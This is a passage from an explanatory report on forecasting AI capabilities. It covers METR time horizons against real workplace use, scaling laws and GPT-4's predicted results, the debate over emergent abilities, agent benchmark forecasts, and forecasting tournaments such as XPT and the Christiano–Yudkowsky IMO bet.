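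These proportions partly reflect Costa's choices, because he selected systems to analyze compute and capability and didn't try to list every evaluation. An audit built around Epoch's index would have found METR less dominant. The small overlap between compute and horizons is harder to attribute to his choices, because adding other benchmarks wouldn't reveal what companies have kept secret. Costa recommends that evaluators retest a common set of models whenever they revise a benchmark.

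### Benchmark horizons and real work

Even a stable benchmark could mislead people forecasting what AI will do at work. Lee notes that benchmark tasks are usually self-contained and easy to check, whereas workplace tasks depend on other people and have goals that may change along the way. The futurist Ramez Naam discussed the gap between benchmarks and work in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), after taking a sceptical view of self-improving AI in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

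Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. He also estimates these 80% time horizons from benchmarks, using a rule of thumb that they double with every five points on the ECI. The benchmark estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long as the figures from staff use.

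METR had expected some gap. Its task lengths reflect how long a generally skilled programmer needs, and a specialist who already knows the problem may be up to ten times as fast, according to Naam. That would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. A constant gap would only delay the trend, and even a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. Naam's claim that the gap is widening is therefore more important. He argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predict. The Google data cover only one period, so they can't show growth.

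OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, provides a partial check. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives its estimated success rates for two lengths of task. Fitting a logistic curve like METR's through the middle of each range gives approximate horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
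| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The horizon doubles about every five months at 50% success, only somewhat slower than the benchmark trend, but it hardly grows at 80%. OpenAI's data therefore support Naam's claim at 80%, the success rate he chose, but much less at 50%, the rate METR usually reports. The 80% figures are also fragile, because they depend on extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the table. If success on the longest tasks in October had been 32% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, while the 50% horizon would barely change.

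OpenAI's own benchmark index was rising quickly over this period. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) puts its growth since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year, compared with 14 in Epoch's public version. By Naam's rule of thumb, that rate would make the 80% horizon grow almost fourfold in seven months. An increase from 13 minutes to 16, or even to 28, is far smaller than that.

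But OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which real tasks they give to AI as the models improved. If they delegate harder work, the success rate understates progress, and if they learn to avoid the models' weaknesses, it overstates progress. The mix of tasks affects the average because success ranges from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing software that serves models to users. If an equal mix of those two tasks shifted to 70% monitoring, average success would rise from 52% to 63% with no change in the models.

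The definition of success can also make a company's claims look inconsistent. In an earlier September post with the same main title, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can do some of these tasks and still fail most assignments lasting four to eight hours.

METR published its own update two days after OpenAI's November post. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new test set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6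 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it is about 18 times the horizon implied by OpenAI's data for October.

The models did worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more varied tests and said the weak results on open-ended work didn't surprise him. These results fit Naam's view of the present, but a score of zero is a poor guide to how soon models will improve, for the same reason that scores near 0% are misleading on a logistic curve.

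In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Richard Hanania, who regards AI as a normal technology, replies to a critic who had cited the exponential growth of METR's horizons and the ECI. He uses one of Naam's charts to argue that such graphs can mislead. Others think progress is already speeding up. Before Naam's November post, thezvi took METR's finding of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic as a sign that AI might take over its own development in less than a year if the trend continued. Naam answers such arguments by attributing much of Anthropic's gain to catching up with the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the gain.

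The two readings are partly compatible, because Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR acknowledges that it may overstate the real improvement, as Infobae reports. Anthropic hasn't published data on real tasks as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't yet compare the index with real work at the company where the reported acceleration is greatest. A monthly record of success by task length would help, especially if Anthropic retested its models on a fixed sample of old assignments.

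## Predicting abilities from training compute

Companies that train AI models can forecast a model's performance from the amount of computation they plan to use. They train a series of small models, measure how the error falls as they use more computation, and extend the curve to the large model they want to build. This works well for a model's average error in predicting text, but much less well for its score on a particular task.

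### What a scaling law predicts

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss on one token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. When researchers average the loss over a large body of text, it falls with training compute along a regular curve, which they call a scaling law:

L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

Here C is training compute and L is the average loss. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because even a perfect model couldn't know exactly what someone will write next. Researchers estimate E, a and b from small training runs.

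Suppose E is 1.5, b is 0.1 and a small model has a loss of 2.5. Each tenfold increase in compute then removes about a fifth of the reducible part of the loss. After four increases, the loss is 1.90, and the typical probability the model gives to the correct token has risen from 8% to 15%.

The curve is smooth partly because the loss averages a huge number of predictions on many subjects, so a sudden improvement on one kind of text barely changes it. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a particular day. They argue that scaling laws make large training runs a safer investment, since a developer can work out beforehand how much compute and data it needs to reach a given loss. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues,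 2022) reports that such curves had already held over more than seven factors of ten.

A more flexible formula can predict less accurately. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tested formulas with two, three and five adjustable constants on Pythia, a public family of models. The extra constants reduced the error on the runs used for fitting from 4.7% to 2.1%, but the error on runs held back for testing fell with three constants and rose with five.

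### OpenAI's advance predictions for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast of this kind. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. The prediction came from a scaling law fitted to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it used no partial results from GPT-4 itself. OpenAI reports that the prediction was highly accurate.

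OpenAI also predicted part of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate for each group. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The other forecasts were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

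The method only covers problems that small models can sometimes solve. OpenAI restricted the fit to problems that every included model solved at least once in many attempts, because it couldn't measure lower pass rates reliably. Someone trying to predict when a new ability will first appear doesn't have such data.

Some trends also change direction. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Among smaller models, performance had fallen as size increased, but GPT-4 did very well. Extrapolating from what looked like a clear trend would have given the wrong answer. Outsiders can't repeat any of these tests because OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size or training compute.

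### Why ten correct steps are harder to predict than one

Many tasks count as solved only if every step is right. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it solves the task with probability p^10:

| Accuracy per step | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
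| 0.99 | 90% |

When a task requires ten correct steps, raising a model's accuracy per step from 0.60 to 0.70 barely changes its success rate, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 25 percentage points. On a test of 50 such tasks, a model with an accuracy of 0.60 per step has a 74% chance of scoring zero, so its developer may see no sign of progress. A small error in forecasting accuracy per step also becomes a larger error in forecasting the share of tasks solved. If the forecast is 0.90 per step and the true figure is 0.93, the model will solve 48% of the tasks instead of the predicted 35%.

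A forecaster who can measure accuracy per step can still predict the sharp rise with the same formula. Much of the debate about sudden abilities concerns how often this is possible.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

Ganguli and colleagues gave three-digit addition as an example of an abrupt change. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got the answer right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was right 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80% of the time.

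Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. One of their examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when shown a single example, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and about eight times the compute, later beat chance. The earlier models' failures were therefore poor evidence that more compute wouldn't help.

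Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that the choice of metric creates many of these jumps. They found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics. One gives credit only for an exactly matching answer, and the other only for ranking the right option first.

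They then tested the explanation on arithmetic with GPT-3 models. When they counted the errors in each answer instead of requiring a perfect one, performance improved smoothly with model size. Using a larger set of test questions, they also found that small models that had appeared to fail completely did better than chance. Finally, they produced artificial "emergent" abilities in image models by requiring several correct classifications in a row.

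The same reasoning makes the addition results look less dramatic. If every answer had four digits and a model got each digit right independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to per-digit accuracies of 32%, 53% and 95%. That is still a large improvement, but the biggest model had 13 times as many parameters as the middle one.

Some of the jumps may also be due to chance. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo point out that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten families of models. That makes almost 90,000 combinations where a jump could appear.

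A weaker form of the original claim still holds. Wei and colleagues had themselves found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved while the models' scores were still near chance, but this didn't allow them to predict when the scores would rise. Even continuous metrics don't always remove the jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues measured the probability that models assigned to correct answers on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar benchmark. This probability began to rise only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level, and the Brier score showed the same pattern.

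*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the metric explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures during single training runs. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo did not claim that genuine emergent abilities were impossible. An all-or-nothing metric can also be the right one. A program with one wrong line may not run at all, so its user sees a sudden improvement when the last error disappears, even if the model improved smoothly.

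Chance during training can also make abilities harder to predict. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that models trained from different random starting points can split into two groups, even when the average changes gradually. Suppose 30% of training runs learn a task and score 90%, while the rest score 25%. A forecast of about 45% would match the average over many runs but be far from the score of any single run.

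### Tests of task forecasts

David Owen (2024) tested how well training compute predicts scores on BIG-Bench. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that Owen could predict aggregate performance but not performance on individual tasks. Averaging would produce this pattern even if every task were equally hard to forecast, because errors on different tasks partly cancel out.

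Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for where predictability disappears. They ran five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and tracked each question separately. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation of more than 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. When they expressed the correct answer's probability as a share of the total for all the listed answers, only about 40% of questions passed that threshold. Even fewer passed when they used accuracy.

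Accuracy is hard to predict because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the correct one. A larger model might raise the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 4%, but raise that of the most likely wrong answer from 1% to 5%. Its loss on the correct answer has improved, but it now gets the question wrong. Switching from accuracy to the Brier score didn't make performance predictable again, because that score also depends on the wrong answers. Smooth metrics therefore help less than the 2023 paper suggested.

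Many researchers predict a task score in two steps, first predicting the loss from compute and then converting the loss into a score. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often the second step works by re-examining 46 tasks from an earlier study to see whether a simple formula relating loss to performance fit closely. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, performance was noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale, changed direction or rose suddenly.

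The result also depended on experimental details. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and found different trends on three of them. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean scaling law in the other. One of the groups had used fewer answer choices. The disagreement on BoolQ, a reading test, is less worrying, because it seemed to have no trend in one study only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses.

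Abilities seem to be easier to predict when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 result that pretraining loss corresponds to capability across different model sizes and designs, as long as the pretraining data don't change. An outsider comparing models from different companies can't hold the data fixed the way a developer can in an experiment.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports better results for forecasts made directly from compute. Its formula predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as the largest run used for fitting, with an average error below 3 percentage points. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that the compute for large training runs doubles about every nine months, and at that rate a 6.7-fold increase takes roughly two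 years. But the fit excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, so the result applies to tasks on which small models have already made measurable progress. It is little evidence that we can predict abilities they don't yet have.

### A forecast of agent scores for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues wanted to forecast the best models from every company, not just larger versions of one model. They compared six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks, repeatedly using earlier models to forecast later ones. Some methods went straight to the benchmark score. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, either an Elo rating, based on users' votes between pairs of answers, or a combined score from other benchmarks. The typical errors for frontier models, in percentage points, were:

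| General measure predicted first | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best two methods used only the release date. Compute may still matter, since a later date reflects both more compute and better algorithms. The comparison is a weak test of long-range forecasting because some test periods lasted only two months.

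For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Elo ratings, which were public for nearly all frontier models. In February 2025 they predicted that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, by January 2026. In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, which was the highest score from a major developer at the turn of the year and about six points below the forecast.

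That is a respectable result. When Pimpale and colleagues wrote the paper, the best public agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 62.2%, so a forecast of no change would have been 19 points too low. They had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they ignored recent advances in reasoning, but this one was too high.

Faulty test problems may explain some of the miss. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything correctly could have scored as low as 84%. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores.

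Pimpale and colleagues separately forecast a score of 54% for models running in their own simple agent software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in that software and 62.2% in the best public alternative, with no additional training compute. A fair test of the 54% forecast therefore has to run newer models in the same simple software rather than use a company's own score.

The same caution applies to their forecasts for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, where they predicted scores of 55% with simple software and 66% with the best available. They also forecast a score of 0.73 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which human experts score 1. They expected AI to match the experts around December 2026, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is so wide that hardly any plausible outcome could count against the forecast.

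### Reinforcement learning and reasoning at run time

The scaling laws described so far use pretraining compute, the computation used to train a model to predict text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, give answers people prefer and solve problems. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this later training can change task scores substantially while pretraining compute stays the same. It also cites evidence that training on test-like tasks can make scores look more predictable, so a smooth curve may partly reflect how companies prepare for benchmarks.

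Reinforcement learning weakens the link further, because it rewards solving problems rather than predicting text. In the ten-step example, suppose a model gets 90% of steps right and then learns to notice and correct half its errors. Its accuracy per step rises to 95%, and its chance of solving the task rises from 35% to 60%, a gain that a forecast based on pretraining compute alone would have missed.

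More computation at run time can have an equally large effect. A model that solves a task 11% of the time has a 68% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. The extra attempts are useful if a computer can check the answers, as it often can in programming, but much less so if nobody can tell which attempt is right.

Pimpale and colleagues fitted almost all their forecasts to models from before this change, and warned that reasoning models might invalidate them. The Epoch AI hindcasts described earlier support the warning, since separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts on three of four measures. A compute-based forecast now needs at least the pretraining compute, the reinforcement-learning compute and the compute allowed for each answer. Costa's audit showed that outsiders often lack even the pretraining figure.

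### From compute to a date

A scaling law relates performance to compute, so predicting when a model will reach a given score also requires estimates of how fast compute will grow and algorithms will improve. Suppose a developer's small runs suggest that a model will reach some score with ten times the compute of today's largest model. If the compute for the largest runs doubles every nine months, a model will reach that score in about two and a half years. If better algorithms also reduce the compute needed by a factor of six each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it will take about ten months.

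The amount of compute at which an ability appears can fall as methods improve. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which training models to follow instructions improved performance only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters. Another group soon achieved the same improvement in smaller models with a different design. A compute threshold measured with today's methods is therefore likely to be too high for later models.

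A developer may also reach the required compute early by putting most of its chips into one training run, or delay the run and use the chips to serve customers. It can finish a model and keep it private for months. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss soon after training began, but that prediction wouldn't have helped an outsider guess when it would release the model.

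## Tournament forecasts made from 2021 to 2023

Most forecasters can't see an AI company's small training runs or its release plans, so they rely on published scores and their own judgement. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, set up a contest to find out how well they could predict AI progress this way.

### Four benchmarks, one year ahead

Steinhardt asked forecasters to predict the frontier score on four benchmarks on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems that his research group had released, and MMLU is the multiple-choice test of academic subjects described earlier. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise actions in video clips. The fourth benchmark measures how well a system classifies CIFAR-10 images altered to fool it.

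He recruited forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. They gave full probability distributions, not just single values. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, but with 60 to 70 participants and four dates, that came to only about $20 per person for each question. The results for the first year were:

| Benchmark | Crowd's forecast for June 2022 | Result |
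|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered CIFAR-10 images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were outside the crowd's 90% intervals. A calibrated forecaster would miss two or more of four independent intervals only about 5% of the time. But both tests measure language models, so a single misjudgement could have caused both misses.

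The MATH record came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. Google happened to publish the result on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts resolved. If Google had published a day later, the record on the deadline would have been about 7%, and the crowd's forecast would have been too high. The later forecasts would still have been far too low. The crowd expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so Google almost reached the 2025 forecast three years early. For this benchmark, looking further ahead didn't make it easier to predict the score or when it would be reached.

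The low pay may have discouraged effort, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought that without the limit there was a 40% chance his MMLU interval would have included the result, but that the MATH result would very probably still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, to predict the MATH score in 2026, using software without the limit. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

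Forecasters had few earlier MATH scores to extrapolate from, but they could have looked at how quickly other language benchmarks had improved after their release. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Models beat the human score on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks, in about a year and a half. Lifland later concluded that he had given this history too little weight.

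### The forecasts for 2023

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score by then was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so he had been slightly too optimistic. The best MMLU score was 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. The Metaculus crowd had expected slightly more progress than he did, and he judged its forecasts slightly better than his own.

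Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month and could read Steinhardt's published predictions. They did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was far above the range they considered likely. At one point their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%.

Steinhardt ranked Metaculus first, himself a close second, then the AI experts and the superforecasters from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with Hypermind last. The two tournament groups had forecast scores for 2024, not 2023, so he compared their forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus. In August 2023, Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance that the 2024 MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. This was a reasonable provisional test, but it assumed that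 the newer Metaculus forecasts were right. Two benchmarks are also too few to rank five forecasters with much confidence.

The paper that set the 69.6% record on MATH also described a method that scored about ten points higher but used training data that the question excluded. If the question had allowed that method, Steinhardt's forecast would probably have looked too pessimistic. Weeks after the deadline, other researchers reported 84.3% by letting GPT-4 write and run code, and readers disagreed about whether such results should count in later rounds.

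Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had listed possible improvements to mathematical models and found it easy to imagine a total gain of about 14 points, but the actual gain was 19. He had named most of the sources of progress but forgotten that newer models would train on more data as well as being larger. His final forecast, which also considered the overall trend, was closer to the actual result than the sum of the improvements he had listed.

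Some people knew more than they could have learned from any trend. One participant in both the Hypermind contest and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament chose not to answer the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score months before the public did.

### Bias and horizon in Metaculus's AI tournament

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a much broader set of forecasts from Metaculus, on questions that would resolve six months to more than six years later. Besides benchmarks, they covered computing power, economic indicators and the number of research papers. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clearly resolved.

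Overall, the forecasts were neither too high nor too low, and the results fell in each part of the crowd's distributions about as often as they should have. But the crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and publications, and these errors partly cancelled out. It also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, though chance could explain that. When a forecast was too high, it was often far too high, with the result below the crowd's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th percentile and the median.

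These questions are weak evidence that AI improves faster in the laboratory than people expect but affects the world more slowly. Some of the computing questions were about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers over six months depends heavily on conference deadlines. Lifland thinks he made a basic mistake on some of these questions by ignoring seasonal variation in paper counts.

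The forecasts were barely more accurate than chance. Their average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numeric questions on Metaculus. Higher scores are better, and a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero, which is better than it sounds. Even a perfect forecast of the total of two dice beats an even spread only two-thirds of the time, because the other rolls give totals that are less likely than an even spread implies. Many of the AI questions also closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus and makes the comparison with the site's average somewhat unfair.

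The scores were not clearly worse for horizons of about two years than for horizons of less than one. This is one of the few direct comparisons of AI forecasts at different horizons, but it doesn't show that forecasts were as accurate two years ahead. Errors could have grown with the horizon if the allowed range grew too, because a forecast with errors twice as large gets the same log score when the question's range is twice as wide.

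### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half subject experts. The organisers designed it to reward persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts after another round of debate.

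By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of them asked about AI performance, and the Forecasting Research Institute calculated how much probability each group had given to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
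| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three benchmarks, these figures are most naturally read as the chance that models would score at least as high as they did. Both groups gave every result less than a 50% chance. Progress was faster than either group expected, so the experts' higher probabilities were better forecasts. Higher probabilities alone would not show this, because optimists always look better than pessimists on this measure, even when progress is slow.

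Part of the gap may have arisen because some forecasters had read more recent news than others. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was 55%, barely above what Minerva had just achieved. Later in the tournament, they raised their forecasts considerably. Steinhardt thinks the experts may have started with higher forecasts simply because they heard about Minerva in time.

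### Why the experts were not better forecasters overall

The experts' advantage on AI didn't extend to the rest of the tournament. Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and it wasn't statistically significant.

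In climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

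The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did on both the AI and climate questions, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. People who choose to work on a technology may be more optimistic about it, or may know about promising research that takes longer than expected to reach the market. There are too few questions to distinguish between these explanations, but they show that someone can look like a good forecaster by being optimistic about a field that happens to move quickly.

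The superforecasters' poor results on AI don't show that they lack general forecasting skill either. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that forecasting skill doesn't necessarily transfer from one domain to another. Most superforecasters earned the title on geopolitical questions, where it is often right to expect little change. Both groups also did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average accuracy would have placed them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

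### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021, a year before the tournament closed, AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky forecast the chance of an AI winning Olympiad gold. They disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance and were looking for something they could test. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI system built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 could win gold under the usual time limits. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

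Christiano had started below 4% and raised his estimate after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. A contestant can sometimes win gold by solving only four of the six problems, so a machine might succeed in a year when several problems suited it. He kept his estimate for solving the hardest problem at 4%. He also wrote that he had almost no trend to extrapolate, and that investment in automated theorem proving had historically been low.

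Christiano also proposed in advance how much the result should count. Yudkowsky had given an AI gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so if an AI won gold, anyone who had trusted them equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight. If none did, Christiano's relative weight would rise by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano later thought that people could reasonably adjust by less, since neither of them had studied the question carefully. He still expected a gold to change his own views substantially, perhaps raising his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40% and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%.

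The result on MATH led Lifland, another forecaster, to move his median date for an Olympiad gold from 2047 to 2033, still eight years too late. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, a trader who thought gold was unlikely pushed the price of "yes" from 58% to 40%.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had performed at gold-medal level on that year's problems. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei on the test conditions. The model had two 4.5-hour sessions, with no internet access or tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google reported a gold-level result within days. The Manifold price rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, and the market eventually resolved "yes" with Christiano's agreement.

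The wording could have affected the outcome of this bet too. Christiano had adopted most of the terms of an existing challenge, which also required the system to be open source. Yudkowsky had said he was forecasting the technical capability by the end of 2025. In a comment reproduced in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano proposed settling the bet by whether an AI built before the contest could win gold. Under a strict open-source rule, OpenAI's unreleased model wouldn't have counted.

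In 2022, Christiano and his readers spent a lot of time discussing programs that might turn geometry into algebra and solve it by brute force. OpenAI instead credited its result to general advances in reinforcement learning and reasoning. A forecaster who knew a great deal about Olympiad problems could therefore still have failed to anticipate the advances that mattered.

The tournament's superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.95 on this question, and the experts had a score of 0.84. These are bad scores, but one miss is only limited evidence of poor calibration.

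### Simple rules and combined forecasts

Individual participants in the tournament failed to beat either "no change" or an extrapolation of the current trend, partly because of the questions the organisers chose. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen, such as the use of a particular weapon, and "no change" is almost unbeatable on such questions. Others were about quantities that change slowly, for which a trend line is hard to beat.

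The overall result shows that forecasters' detailed knowledge didn't reliably make up for the extra errors that came with it, even though they had months to discuss the questions. A person may still be able to improve on a trend line for AI, because "no change" was a poor forecast there: frontier scores rose on all three benchmarks.

Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than expertise did. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile of individuals to the 84th. There was weak evidence that the median was more accurate than a forecast of no change, but no evidence that it was more accurate than a forecast that the trend would continue.

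The arithmetic is simplest for an average, though a median works for similar reasons:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their forecasts

Averaging forecasts removes the errors on which people differ but leaves the error they share, so it couldn't have corrected the 2022 MATH forecasts. Suppose three people forecast scores of 10%, 20% and 30%. If the result is 25%, their squared errors average 92, and the squared error of their average forecast is 25. If the result is 50%, those figures are 967 and 900. Averaging reduces the squared error by 67 in both cases, but that is 73% of the error in the first case and only 7% in the second.

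For the same reason, adding more forecasters soon stops helping much. If any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, going from 25 forecasters to 100 reduces the variance of the average forecast's error by only 3%. Questions in Metaculus's AI tournament attracted between 25 and 100 forecasters, and those with more forecasters had no better scores.

Combining forecasts also improved accuracy in general forecasting tournaments, for both superforecasters and regular forecasters, according to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024). The combined superforecasters scored 0.146 and the combined regular forecasters 0.195, where lower is better. In an autumn 2025 contest for forecasting bots, 86% of the winners combined several forecasts, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. That figure would be more informative if we also knew how many of the losing bots did so.

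### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

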